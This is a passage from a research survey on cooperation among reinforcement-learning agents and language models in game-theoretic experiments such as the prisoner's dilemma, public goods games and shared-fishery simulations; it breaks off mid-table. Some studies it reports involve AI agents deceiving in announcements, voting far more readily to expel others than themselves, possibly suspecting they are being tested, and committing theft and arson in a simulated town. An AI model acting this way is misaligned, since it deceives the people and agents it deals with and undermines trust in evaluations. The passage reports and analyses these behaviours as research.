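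In all these experiments, the researchers supplied the norm. It is harder for agents to learn what reputations should mean. In *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Anastassacos, García and colleagues got at least 90% cooperation only after giving 5% of the agents a fixed behaviour and the others an extra reward based on an imagined meeting with themselves. In *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment* (2024), adding extra rewards to a reputation system raised cooperation in some environments but lowered it in more competitive ones that already contained many agents meant to steer the rest.

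When agents invent a norm, it may be a strange one. In *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026), ten agents learned how to act and how to rate each other. Cooperation lowered the opponent's score by about 1 and defection raised it by the same amount. The agents settled into an alternating pattern that none could profitably break alone. This pattern is closer to taking turns than to what people mean by a good reputation.

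### Agents that predict themselves

Independent learners go wrong partly because they treat their partner as a fixed part of the environment. Meulemans and colleagues argue that these learners also err by leaving their own policy out of the world they are predicting. The "embedded" agents they propose predict their own actions along with everything else. Such an agent can learn that it and its partner tend to act alike, perhaps because both run on the same base model, and can then treat its own choice as evidence about its partner's.

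Suppose I think you will make the same choice as I do with probability *s*. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, I expect 3*s* if I cooperate and *s* + 5(1 − *s*) if I defect, so I cooperate if *s* is above 5/7, or about 71%. This extends the philosophers' argument for cooperating with a copy of oneself to partners who are only similar. Demekas and colleagues' identical agents reached the same result by accident, because they made a separate forecast for each action.

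Meulemans and colleagues prove that these agents approach what they call a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent plays a best reply given its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are to it. The proof requires the agent's hypotheses to include the true description of the world, including the agent itself. Their ideal agent, which no real computer could run in full, meets this condition by considering every computable world. It gives more weight to simpler worlds, and a world with two copies of one program has a shorter description than a world with two different programs, so the agent expects some similarity from the start.

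The cooperation here depends on the controversial argument about copies, though it isn't built into any agent's goals. An agent that wrongly believed its partner was similar would cooperate and get a payoff of 0.

### From extortion to cooperation

Several of the same researchers tested a more practical approach in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026). They trained small neural networks to play 100 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 2. Each learner played half its games against another learner and half against simple players with fixed, randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating after each possible outcome. The learners were not told which kind of opponent they had, so they had to infer it from the moves.

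Learners in this mixed pool came to cooperate with each other under two training methods, one of which was ordinary independent learning. Weis and colleagues explain this result in stages and ran a separate experiment for each stage.

First, varied opponents teach an agent to adapt during a game. Defecting is the best reply to most random players, but some reward cooperation enough to make it worthwhile. About one in eight would do so if the random players responded only to the learner's last move. An agent trained against random players learned to identify its opponent within a game and switch to the best reply, without any change to its network. Researchers call this in-context learning.

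Second, an agent that adapts in this way can be extorted, because it will cooperate on unfair terms if those are the best it can get. Weis and colleagues froze the adaptive agent and trained a new one against it with ordinary independent learning. The new agent earned about 1.25 per round, compared with 1 for mutual cooperation. Under these payoffs, the adaptive agent therefore earned at most 0.5.

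Third, they trained two of these extortioners against each other. Each rewarded the other for cooperating and adapted to the other's pressure, and both became more cooperative within games. Further training reinforced the change.

Extortion leads to cooperation here because each agent can both extort the other and learn to give in. Two of Press and Dyson's extortioners would hold each other to the payoff for mutual defection, because their rules are fixed and neither can give in. The third stage was less reliable than the first two. With ordinary independent learning, some pairs moved towards cooperation and later collapsed into mutual defection, depending on the random starting point.

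### Does this cooperation count as emergent?

The result meets the definition used here, because each learner's reward was its own payoff and nobody instructed it to reciprocate or told it how its partner learns. This is a stronger case than the shared reward networks, which the designers selected for the good of the group.

This result is poor evidence that interdependence is enough for cooperation, because the outcome depended on which training partners the designers chose. Weis and colleagues also trained learners only against each other, without the random players, and these learners ended up defecting even though they played the same game for the same payoffs and depended on each other just as much.

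Learners in the mixed pool also defected if they were told at the start whom they were facing. An agent that is told this doesn't need to work out who its opponent is, so it can adapt to the fixed players and defect against other learners. That leaves no adaptive partner to extort, so the pressure towards cooperation never develops.

The cooperation is also selective. Agents trained this way look for the best reply, and the best reply to someone who always cooperates is to defect. They are robust to exploitation, but they would exploit such a partner. They may also have cooperated partly because they were too simple to make use of the game's fixed length. Weis and colleagues say that 100 rounds is close enough to an endless game for networks this small, but a more capable agent might defect by backward induction.

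Weis and colleagues expect the method to extend to large language models, which already adapt in context and train on varied material. But those models will often know a good deal about who they are dealing with, from account names, shared records or a familiar writing style, and in this experiment knowing the opponent was enough to bring back defection.

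## Controlled games between language models

The learners in the previous section started with no habits, but a language model already has many when it plays its first game. It has learned to imitate human text, which includes a great deal about promises, revenge and the prisoner's dilemma itself. Its developer has then trained it to be helpful and avoid harm. Two such models may therefore cooperate for reasons that have little to do with the payoffs.

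How often a model cooperates seems to depend heavily on its developer. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that models played similarly in competitive and coordination games, and came close to the strategies recommended in game theory. But their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer explained more of the variation in cooperation and trust than its size, generation or reasoning ability did.

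### How researchers run a game

A language model plays by answering a written prompt. In the CoopEval experiments, Tewolde and colleagues name the actions A0 and A1, list the points for each combination of moves, and tell the model to maximise its own total. The model gives a probability for each action, usually after reasoning in writing, and a program picks a move at random using those probabilities. In their prisoner's dilemma, a player gets 3 points for defecting against a cooperator, 2 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect, and 0 for cooperating with a defector.

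A model can't recall its earlier moves unless the prompt lists them, so researchers paste the history of a repeated game into every new prompt. The number of rounds they include sets the length of the model's memory. Tewolde and colleagues included the last three rounds and stated that there was an 80% chance of another round after each one. In practice, they ran a fixed 15 rounds and weighted each in proportion to the chance that the game would have lasted that long, so later rounds counted less.

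The usual measure is the cooperation rate, the share of decisions in which a model cooperated. This rate can hide exploitation, because 50% could mean that both players cooperate half the time or that one always cooperates and the other never does. It helps to look at each player's payoff as well.

### Four dilemmas, six models

Tewolde and colleagues used four games:

| Game | All cooperate | All defect | One player defects alone |
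|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2 each | 1 each | 3 for the defector, 0 for the other |
| Public goods game, three players | 1.5 each | 1 each | 2 for the defector, 1 for each of the others |
| Traveller's dilemma | 5 each | 2 each | 6 for naming 4 against 5, and 2 for the other |
| Trust game | 10 each | 4 each | 20 for a second player who keeps everything, 0 for the first |

In the traveller's dilemma, each player names a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both players get that many points. If they don't, the player who named the lower number gets that number plus 2, and the other player gets the lower number minus 2. The best reply to 5 is therefore 4, the best reply to 4 is 3, and so on down to 2.

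In the trust game, the first player has already invested 1 unit in the second player's business and decides whether to invest 4 more. The business quadruples the money, and the second player decides whether to share the proceeds equally or keep them. Both choose at the same time. The first player earns more by investing more if the second shares, but the second always earns more by keeping everything.

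The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one that reasoned before answering and one that didn't. Every combination of models played each game three times.

In single rounds without any help, all the models except GPT-4o defected almost every time. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time, though only about 20% in the public goods game. The others profited from this. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4o averaged 0.72 points, less than it would have got from mutual defection, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.28. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) also reports that, of nine models, all but GPT-4o defected essentially every time in a standard single round.

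### What each mechanism added

Tewolde and colleagues then added one mechanism at a time. Repetition and reputation work as they do in game theory. The reputation mechanism changed partners every round and showed each model its new partner's recent record. A second version also showed the records of that partner's earlier partners.

A mediator is a program that plays for anyone who delegates to it, following a plan everyone can see. In the prisoner's dilemma, a good mediator cooperates if both players delegate and defects on behalf of a player who delegates alone. If you delegate, I get a payoff of 2 by delegating and at most 1 by playing for myself. If you don't delegate, I get the same payoff by delegating as by defecting.

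A contract adds payments between the players, for example by requiring anyone who defects to pay the other player 2. If you cooperate, I now get 2 by cooperating and 3 − 2 = 1 by defecting. If you defect, I get 0 + 2 = 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, since our payments cancel out. So I do better by cooperating in both cases.

The models wrote the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which to use. A contract took effect only if every player signed it. The table shows how much of the possible gain each mechanism achieved, where 0% is the average payoff if everybody defects and 100% is the payoff if everybody cooperates. The figures for single games were rescaled from the published payoffs.

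| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average | Average after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation, partner's record | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% | not calculated |
| Reputation, longer chain of records | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% | not calculated |
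| Mediator | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% | 100% |

Contracts did best overall, and the models were good at writing them. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made contributing at least as good as keeping the money whatever the others did, so a model with such a contract in force didn't have to predict what the others would do.

A player who was too generous could also lose out under a contract. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have got if nobody had contributed. Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78, more than it would have got from full cooperation. The averages varied widely between the three repeats, so a few lopsided deals may explain these results.

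Reputation did worst, even though the same theorem that covers the other mechanisms shows that a detailed enough record can sustain cooperation. The models sensibly defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round. But they cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record, so an agent gained very little from a good record. Each model had to work out for itself what a record meant, whereas the simple learners in Chiva Gil's experiments were given a norm for judging others.

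### When higher-paid models spread

To see which models would last, Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population that began with equal shares of the six models. Over 1,000 steps, models that earned more than average became more common and the rest became rarer. The models did not learn during the simulation because it used payoffs from games they had already played.

Without a mechanism, selection removed what little cooperation there was, because GPT-4o died out. With repetition, mediators or contracts, the final population achieved nearly all of the possible gain. The result for repetition is the most striking, because that share rose from 59% to 99% without anyone enforcing anything. The researchers couldn't run the same calculation for reputation, because a model's payoff there doesn't break down into separate match-ups.

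This is good evidence that cooperation under these three mechanisms doesn't depend on altruistic models. In their written reasoning, the models mostly justified their choices by their own payoffs and by equilibrium play, as expected given their instructions. But the simulation started from a mix of models that favoured cooperation. Universal defection remains an equilibrium under all three mechanisms, so a population made up mostly of persistent defectors might keep defecting. The simulation also selected only among six existing models, so it didn't test how they would fare against a new one built to exploit them.

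### The public goods game and reasoning models

Tewolde and colleagues told their models to be selfish. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues left goals out of the prompt, so their experiment is better evidence of what models do by default. Seven agents played 15 rounds of the public goods game described earlier, choosing each round between a group with rewards and punishments and a group without.

Members of the first group had 20 extra tokens to spend on rewarding or punishing each other. A reward cost the giver 1 token and gave the receiver 1, while a punishment cost 1 token and took 3 from its target. The researchers shuffled the agents' names every round so that no agent could build a personal reputation.

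The table shows the average contribution out of 20 tokens, how often agents contributed 5 or fewer, and how often they chose the group with sanctions.

| Model | Average contribution | Free-riding | Chose sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 0% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 98% |
| o3-mini, high effort (one run) | 12.6 | 30% | 70% |
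| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 100% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 43% |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 51% | 48% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 28% |

The first four are ordinary language models, and their contributions rose or stayed high. The others are OpenAI models trained to reason at length before answering. Contributions by o1-mini fell to zero. At low and medium reasoning effort, o3-mini contributed roughly the same middling amount whatever happened. At high effort, it kept switching between cooperating and defecting, as did o1-preview.

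People in the human experiment that inspired this one contributed 18.3 tokens on average, slightly less than Llama. They enforced cooperation mostly by punishing each other, with 1.66 punishments for every reward. Every model gave more rewards than punishments, and GPT-4o didn't punish at all. A group that only rewards may do well until a member free-rides, but none of the ordinary models did, so the experiment didn't test this.

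Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning can make models less cooperative. The title of their paper goes further and calls the models corrupted by it. There are reasons to be careful. All the reasoning models came from one company, and two of the five versions had a single run each. The three versions of o3-mini, which differ only in effort, contributed more as effort increased. (The high-effort version also free-rode more than the other two and earned the least of any model in the table, so this isn't a clean result in the other direction either.)

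### Is reasoning the cause?

Newer results don't support a general rule that reasoning models defect more. In CoopEval, Gemini 3 Flash defected both with and without reasoning, and Qwen3-30B defected although it isn't a reasoning model. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train all their models on text produced by reasoning models, which could have spread the tendency to defect. In the comparison across companies, the developer also mattered more than reasoning ability.

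The cleanest way to test the effect of written reasoning is to switch it on and off in the same model. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this as part of a larger study of memory. Two or three copies of the same model played four dilemmas for up to 500 rounds, with a 99% chance of continuing after each round. The researchers varied how many past rounds the prompt included, from none to 80.

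When the models wrote out their reasoning, a longer memory of past rounds reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the other 10, cooperation stayed at 95% or more. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 92% of prisoner's dilemma rounds when it could see the last two rounds and in 21% when it could see the last 80. Five of the seven models cooperated in nearly every round of the prisoner's dilemma, as long as they could see at least one previous round.

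Removing the written reasoning usually reduced the decline. The largest difference was for Llama-3.3-70B with 80 rounds of memory, which cooperated 100% of the time without reasoning and 6.9% of the time with it. But Liu and colleagues picked the game with the largest effect for each model. For Llama, that must have been the trust game, because it cooperated in every round of the other three even with reasoning.

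The written reasoning often listed past defections, which may have made another easier to justify. This fits a narrower claim than the title *Corrupted by Reasoning* suggests. Reasoning seems to make a model act more consistently on whatever it considers, so it will defect more if it considers its own points in the current round or a long list of past defections.

These games can also produce the opposite result. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* told each model how similar the other player was to it. Many cooperated when the reported similarity was high, consistent with the argument for cooperating with a copy. Greater reasoning effort brought their behaviour closer to the theory.

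The exceptions included a GPT model that defected at every level of similarity and a Claude model whose cooperation rate peaked at 70% when the reported similarity was 80%, then fell to zero as similarity rose further. No version of the theory predicts this drop, because the argument for cooperating only gets stronger as the players become more alike.

### Teams and rivals

In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, Tonini and Galke (2025) tested a theory from research on humans. According to the theory, neither repeated interaction nor competition between groups reliably sustains cooperation alone, but the two together do, even between people meeting for the first time.

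Six copies of a small model played repeated prisoner's dilemmas with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Any player could end a match early and move on to another opponent. There were three versions:

- *Repetition:* everybody played everybody, and each agent's goal was the highest personal score.
- *Group competition:* two teams of three played only against each other, and the goal was the highest team score.
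- *Both:* everybody played everybody, teammates included, and the goal was the highest team and personal score.

The table gives cooperation rates over all rounds, with first moves against a new opponent in brackets.

| Model | Repetition | Group competition | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 22% (27%) | 23% (26%) | 32% (39%) |
| Phi-4 reasoning | 21% (29%) | 13% (29%) | 43% (43%) |
| Cogito 14B | 50% (61%) | 59% (71%) | 55% (65%) |

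Qwen3 and Phi-4 cooperated most when the two conditions were combined, as the theory predicts. Cogito cooperated most under group competition alone. It also scored worst on questions about the rules and the state of the game, so Tonini and Galke suspect its cooperation came more from habit than from strategy.

However, the instructions changed along with the structure. An agent trying to raise its team's total faces no dilemma in a match with a teammate, as in the earlier example of one company that owns both players. Only the combined version had matches between teammates, and they made up 6 of its 15 matches. If matches were equally long and Phi-4 treated its rivals as it did under group competition, it would need to cooperate with teammates about 88% of the time to reach an overall rate of 43%. Tonini and Galke do find that most of the increase came from matches within teams.

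The rise in first-move cooperation seems harder to explain this way, because the prompt hid the opponent's identity and team until the second round. But an agent could still work out that two of its five possible opponents were teammates. If I care only about my team's total points and think an unknown opponent will cooperate with probability *p*, cooperating gains my team 3 − 2*p* against a teammate and costs it 1 + *p* against a rival. On average it pays when

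0.4 × (3 − 2*p*) > 0.6 × (1 + *p*),

which means when *p* is below about 43%. Qwen3 and Phi-4 cooperated on 39% and 43% of first moves. Following the instructions could therefore account for this result too, at least for an agent that ignored its personal score and how many points it gave the other team.

A better test would keep the goal the same in all three versions and change only who plays whom. The experiment also ran only five tournaments per condition for each model, and the confidence intervals for first moves under repetition and under the combined version overlap for both Qwen3 and Phi-4. The results show that small models respond to being on a team, but not yet that combining repetition with rivalry has a distinct effect.

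### One game, many stories

The wording of a game can matter as much as its payoffs. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) prints two prompts for a ten-round game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. One labels the choices "Cooperate" and "Defect", while the other describes them as cooperating fairly or exploiting the other person for personal gain. Both tell the model to maximise its points, so any difference in behaviour would have to come from the wording.

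Framing affects people too. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) cites an experiment in which people's cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma depended on whether the game's name suggested a community or a market.

The largest test of this kind for language models comes from Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GT-HarmBench*. They wrote 490 realistic stories with the structure of a prisoner's dilemma. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons while a rival state makes the same decision. Several of their models also took part in CoopEval, though not always with the same settings:

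| Model | Abstract single round, instructed to maximise own points | Realistic story |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | cooperated about half the time | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | almost never | 75% |
| GPT-5.2 | almost never | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | almost never | 18% |
| Qwen3-30B | almost never | 13% |

Among the 15 models, results for the stories ranged from 2% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 98% for Claude Opus 4.5. When Cobben and colleagues removed the stories and left only the payoffs, the models defected 91% of the time on average. Adding numbers to a story had a smaller effect, reducing the rate of socially best choices by 10.6 percentage points across the prisoner's dilemma and chicken combined.

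So modern models defect in single-round dilemmas when they are given bare payoff tables, but not in many realistic descriptions. I wouldn't attribute the results in the second column purely to concern for the other player. An arms race endangers civilians on both sides, and that danger may be why a model recommends limits. A story brings in people who don't appear in the payoff table, which is a good reason to test models on stories but makes the results harder to interpret.

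Rewording a game doesn't always change the outcome. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues retold their public goods game as a narrative, Llama-3.3-70B still mostly cooperated and o1-mini still mostly defected. But *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) found that varying a bluffing game's prompt among three supposedly equivalent versions had large effects, which differed between the two models tested. Ten games per condition were too few to measure the size of these effects precisely.

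A cooperation rate measured with only one prompt may reflect the prompt as much as the model, so the obvious control is to run every game in several wordings and report the whole range of results. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) argues for this and applies it to the prisoner's dilemma, varying the framing of the payoffs and the way the prompt presents past moves.

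### Did the models recognise the game?

A model that has seen thousands of discussions of the prisoner's dilemma might repeat the textbook answer without working it out. Many researchers try to prevent this by replacing the names of the actions with neutral labels. Tewolde and colleagues used "A0" and "A1", and Tonini and Galke used "action_a" and "action_b".

This disguise is easy to see through. In a sample of reasoning that Tewolde and colleagues print, Gemini 3 Flash lists the four payoffs and immediately identifies "a classic Prisoner's Dilemma". It then correctly calculates that defecting is better by 1 whatever the other player does. The sample doesn't show whether the model would have reached the same answer in a game it didn't recognise.

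Less familiar games help a little in judging whether familiarity explains the models' results. Tewolde and colleagues believe they were the first to test AI agents on the traveller's dilemma and on this form of the trust game. The models achieved only 36% of the possible gain in the repeated traveller's dilemma but 89% in the trust game, which is higher than in the prisoner's dilemma. Familiarity alone doesn't explain why the games rank in that order.

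Changing the payoffs is a stronger control because it can make the textbook answer wrong. If the temptation payoff in CoopEval's game fell from 3 to 1.5 and the sucker's payoff rose from 0 to 1.5, a selfish player would do better by cooperating whatever its partner did. A model that still defected would be repeating the textbook answer instead of responding to the payoffs. As a check, Cobben and colleagues included 28 scenarios without any conflict of interest, and nearly every model chose the best action in all of them. The models therefore don't defect merely because a prompt looks like game theory.

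Models might also behave well because they know they are being tested. Cobben and colleagues had another model check the written reasoning of ten models for signs that they suspected a test, and it found such signs in 0.34% of samples. A model could suspect a test without writing that down.

### Obedience, imitation and strategy

A model that defects when told to maximise its points is following its instructions, as is one that cooperates when the prompt sets a team goal. Researchers can separate the effect of the instructions from the model's own tendencies by keeping the game fixed and varying the goal, or by leaving the goal out, as Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues did.

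Obedience can't be the whole explanation, because models sometimes fail to cooperate even when the task calls for it. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) describes a setting in which agents lose nothing by sharing information and sharing always serves the objective. Some models withheld it anyway. In their private notes they treated information as something to bargain with, as if in a market. The notes may be rationalisations, but the behaviour is consistent with a habit picked up from human text.

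In *GT-HarmBench*, a trusted third party that privately recommended actions to both players raised the rate of socially best choices by 31 percentage points, averaged over all the games. Like the shared signals that Hyland considers, a recommendation can help players coordinate but gives a selfish player no reason to cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma, so a model that cooperates there because of a recommendation is following advice rather than self-interest. CoopEval's mediator differs because it plays the moves itself and punishes any player who stays out.

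Imitation is harder to rule out. A language model tends to continue the pattern in its prompt, so it may cooperate only because its history is full of cooperation. In trust games with 80 rounds of memory, Liu and colleagues replaced all but the last two rounds with invented records of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested. They take this as proof that the content of the memory matters and not its length, which seems right. But a player that reciprocates would also respond to a history of cooperation, so the result doesn't distinguish reciprocity from imitation.

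A history in which the two players behave differently would distinguish reciprocation from a tendency to repeat one's own past moves. If a model has always cooperated and an exploitative opponent has always defected, the model would cooperate if it continued its own pattern and defect if it reciprocated. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were more cooperative than people in such tests and especially forgiving when the opponent defected only occasionally. Llama 3 was uncooperative unless its opponent always cooperated, which is odd for a selfish player because it could exploit such an opponent without risk.

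Researchers can also change how long the game is likely to last. A strategic player should stop cooperating when too few further rounds are likely. Tewolde and colleagues tried continuation probabilities of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and found that it made little difference. But theory doesn't predict a difference between those values, because with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, grim trigger can sustain cooperation at any probability of at least (3 − 2)/(3 − 1), or 0.5. A run at 0.3 would be more informative, because if the models still cooperated as often, they would be doing so for some reason other than the value of future rounds.

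## Simulated societies and observed groups of agents

In a two-move game, researchers give a language model its exact options and the payoff for each result. Deployed agents usually have to work these out for themselves, and they can also talk, make rules or beg for help. Researchers have built simulations that allow more of this, in settings that range from a shared lake to a small town. In 2026, investigators also documented a large group of agents that cooperated without anyone having planned it.

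### One season at the lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin et al., 2024) introduced GovSim, which includes a fishery where five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately chooses its catch. The agents then see all the catches and talk, and the remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the fishery is gone. A run lasts at most 12 months.

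If each agent catches 10 tons, 50 remain and the lake refills. They can do this all year and end with 120 tons each.

Suppose one agent takes 20 tons in the first month and the others take 10 each. That leaves 40 tons, which grow to 80. For the lake to refill, the five agents can take only 30 tons in the second month, or 6 each. Over the two months, the greedy agent gets 26 tons instead of 20 and the others get 16 each. An agent thus gains by overfishing if everyone cuts back equally to let the lake recover, although the group catches 90 tons instead of 100. If all five take 20 tons, the lake is empty after a month and nobody catches anything more.

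Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times in the fishery and in each of two other scenarios with the same arithmetic. GPT-4o did best, sustaining the resource for the full year in 8 of 15 runs. Claude 3 Opus did so in 7 and GPT-4-turbo in 6, but most of the other models never did. Four models, including Llama-3-70B, used up the resource in the first month of every run.

Agents may deplete the shared resource because they miscalculate how much they can sustainably take, rather than because they are greedy. When Piatti and colleagues asked the models to choose a catch without any group involved, none chose a sustainable amount more than 30% of the time. The models that did better on these questions also kept the resource going longer. Reminding agents that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount added four months to the average survival time. Piatti and colleagues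 present this as moral reasoning, since it involves considering what would happen if everybody did the same. But the reminder also gave the agents the sustainable limit, which they were bad at calculating.

Conversation also helped, as agents that couldn't talk overused the resource by 22%. But it gave only limited protection against a newcomer instructed to maximise its own profit. When one joined four GPT-4o agents after three months, the number of runs that lasted the year fell from 8 to 5. In one successful run, the others persuaded the newcomer to catch less.

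### Later models, with kings and laws

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) tested eleven models, most of them newer, in a similar game with four agents. An agent earns 1 point for every $3 it takes from a pool of $120, and the four share the value of whatever they leave. Taking $3 reduces the agent's own share by 0.75 points, so it gains a net 0.25 points while the other three lose 2.25 between them.

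Borah gives detailed results for six of the models. With four equal agents, five of the six kept the pool going for all 12 rounds in every run. When Borah made one agent a "king", who moves last and may take everything that is left, the average survival rate across the six models fell from 90% to 23%.

This looks like exploitation, and it also hurt many of the kings themselves. The GPT-4o mini kings took 96% of what remained, and the pool collapsed in the first round. By then all four agents together had earned about 42 points, whereas each agent averaged 258 in the game between equals. A selfish but patient king would have taken less. In the surviving runs that Borah describes, the GPT-4o and o3 kings took little until the last round and then took a large share. Patient self-interest could explain this as well as generosity could.

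In Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, five agents again share a lake, but each needs 7 units of fish per round. An agent that falls short and has no savings drops out for good. Rehm let some groups write laws as short computer programs and pass them by majority vote. A law could limit catches, redistribute savings or expel an agent. Eight models played five runs each in every condition:

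| Lake | Sustainable catch per round | The five agents' need | Runs without starvation, no laws | Runs without starvation, with laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plenty of fish | 50 | 35 | 21 of 40 | 30 of 40 |
| Just enough on average | 35 | 35 | 2 of 40 | 2 of 40 |
| Too few fish | falls to 28 | 35 | 0 of 40 | 1 of 40 |

The improvement with plenty of fish could be due to chance, since it isn't statistically significant once Rehm corrects for the number of comparisons. The result without laws is a problem for the view that interdependence is enough for cooperation, because nearly half of the groups failed even though all the agents needed the lake and it could easily feed them.

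In the poorest lake, 28 units would feed exactly four agents, so expelling one could save the rest. Agents often proposed laws that would do this, but across the three lakes they passed only 1.6% of those whose preview named the agent to be expelled. They were also much more willing to expel each other than themselves. Qwen 3.5 122B voted for its own proposals 85% of the time when the preview named another agent, and 3% of the time when it named its own agent.

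Laws that delayed an expulsion passed more often than laws that expelled someone immediately, but they also differed in other ways. Rehm therefore had the models vote on different versions of the same law. They approved it 8% of the time when the expulsion was immediate and the preview named the victim, and 55% of the time when the expulsion would happen later. In another set of votes, adding one sentence to the prompt raised the rate at which models approved their own removal from 2.5% to 91%, so results from a single prompt are weak evidence that a model is self-sacrificing or selfish.

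In the poorest lake, letting the models reason at length raised the number of runs without starvation from 1 to 11 of 40, and so did giving the group a treasury of 100 units. Every group that succeeded with longer reasoning expelled members, while ten of the eleven that succeeded with a treasury kept all five. If the agents had fished sustainably, the treasury could have covered a shortage of 7 units per round for 14 rounds, longer than the whole game. Most groups with a treasury still failed, so scarcity wasn't their only problem.

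### Lying in a game of war and ecology

Some dilemmas combine a shared resource with the chance to rob a neighbour. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that build industry and armies while drawing on a common biosphere. An agent with 5 military blocks that attacks a neighbour with 2 loses 2 of its own and can seize up to 3 blocks of industry. An agent can therefore gain by attacking a weaker neighbour, but everyone loses if the biosphere runs out.

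The researchers also misled the agents. They told them that green industry would regenerate the biosphere, when it could only slow the damage.

In some versions, agents announced their next attack, and some announcements were deceptive even when the agents had no permission to lie. With permission, they deceived more often, mainly by bluffing and diversion rather than backstabbing. Announcements reduced the risk of extinction but did not stop the fighting. When agents could see their neighbours' resources, they attacked more, but more of the biosphere survived and more agents coexisted.

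So conflict and conservation can increase together, and a researcher who measured only one of them would get the wrong impression. The agents' motives are also hard to judge, because an agent that doesn't do what it announced may have changed its mind, and one that damages the biosphere may believe what the researchers told it about green industry. Depletion and lying both fell when agents learned the true state of the biosphere.

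### Moving house for the common good

Li, Jia and Zhao (2025), in *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society*, placed 225 agents in nine residential blocks with room for 50 each. If ρ is the filled share of a block, each agent living there has a satisfaction of 2ρ when the block is up to half full and 1.5 − ρ when it is fuller. With 25 agents in every block, everyone gets the maximum satisfaction of 1.

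An agent would rather live in a slightly crowded block than a slightly empty one. If one block has 20 residents and another has 30, their residents get 0.8 and 0.9. One agent moving between them has these effects:

| Move | Effect on the mover | Effect on everyone else, in total |
|---|---|---|
| From the block of 20 to the block of 30 | +0.08 | −1.36 |
| From the block of 30 to the block of 20 | −0.06 | +1.38 |

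Moving to the emptier block is cooperation as defined here. But once every block has 25 residents, even selfish agents would stay, because nobody gains by moving. The difficulty is in reaching that state. Suppose one block is empty and the others have about 28 residents, who get about 0.94 each. An agent that moves into the empty block alone gets only 0.04, and its old neighbours gain a total of 0.54. Even an agent that cared equally about everyone would have no reason to go first, so the group would have to coordinate.

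Li and colleagues found that OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini and the small Qwen2.5-7B mostly put their own satisfaction first, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and the DeepSeek models consistently favoured total satisfaction, even when that lowered their own.

The word "emergence" in the title somewhat overstates the result, because the prompt told each agent to consider both its own satisfaction and the total. This asked the model to give others' satisfaction some weight and left it to choose how much (λ). A model may have favoured the total because it treated the prompt as an optimisation problem. But all the models faced the same task, so the difference between them is some evidence about their training.

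Li and colleagues also gave some groups a message board, where agents posted anonymously and liked each other's messages. After each round, the half of the messages with the fewest likes disappeared. Models that usually made selfish moves made significantly more altruistic ones when they had the board. Li and colleagues attribute this to social norms. The board could also have helped agents coordinate, which can matter as much as goodwill in this game.

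### Five towns with the same rules

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), from the company Emergence AI, describes the most open-ended of these simulations. Ten agents live for 15 days in a virtual town with more than 40 locations, live news and New York's weather. They have more than 120 tools and can vote at the town hall, give each other credits, throw punches, steal and set fire to buildings. The rules forbid theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding.

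An agent dies if it runs out of energy or if the others vote to remove it, and a proposal needs 70% approval to pass. According to Emergence AI's *Emergence World*, a post about the same project, agents had to earn their energy through certain actions. The researchers set up five towns that differed only in the models running the agents:

| Model | Alive at the end | Punches, thefts and arson | Confirmed deceptions |
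|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 5 |
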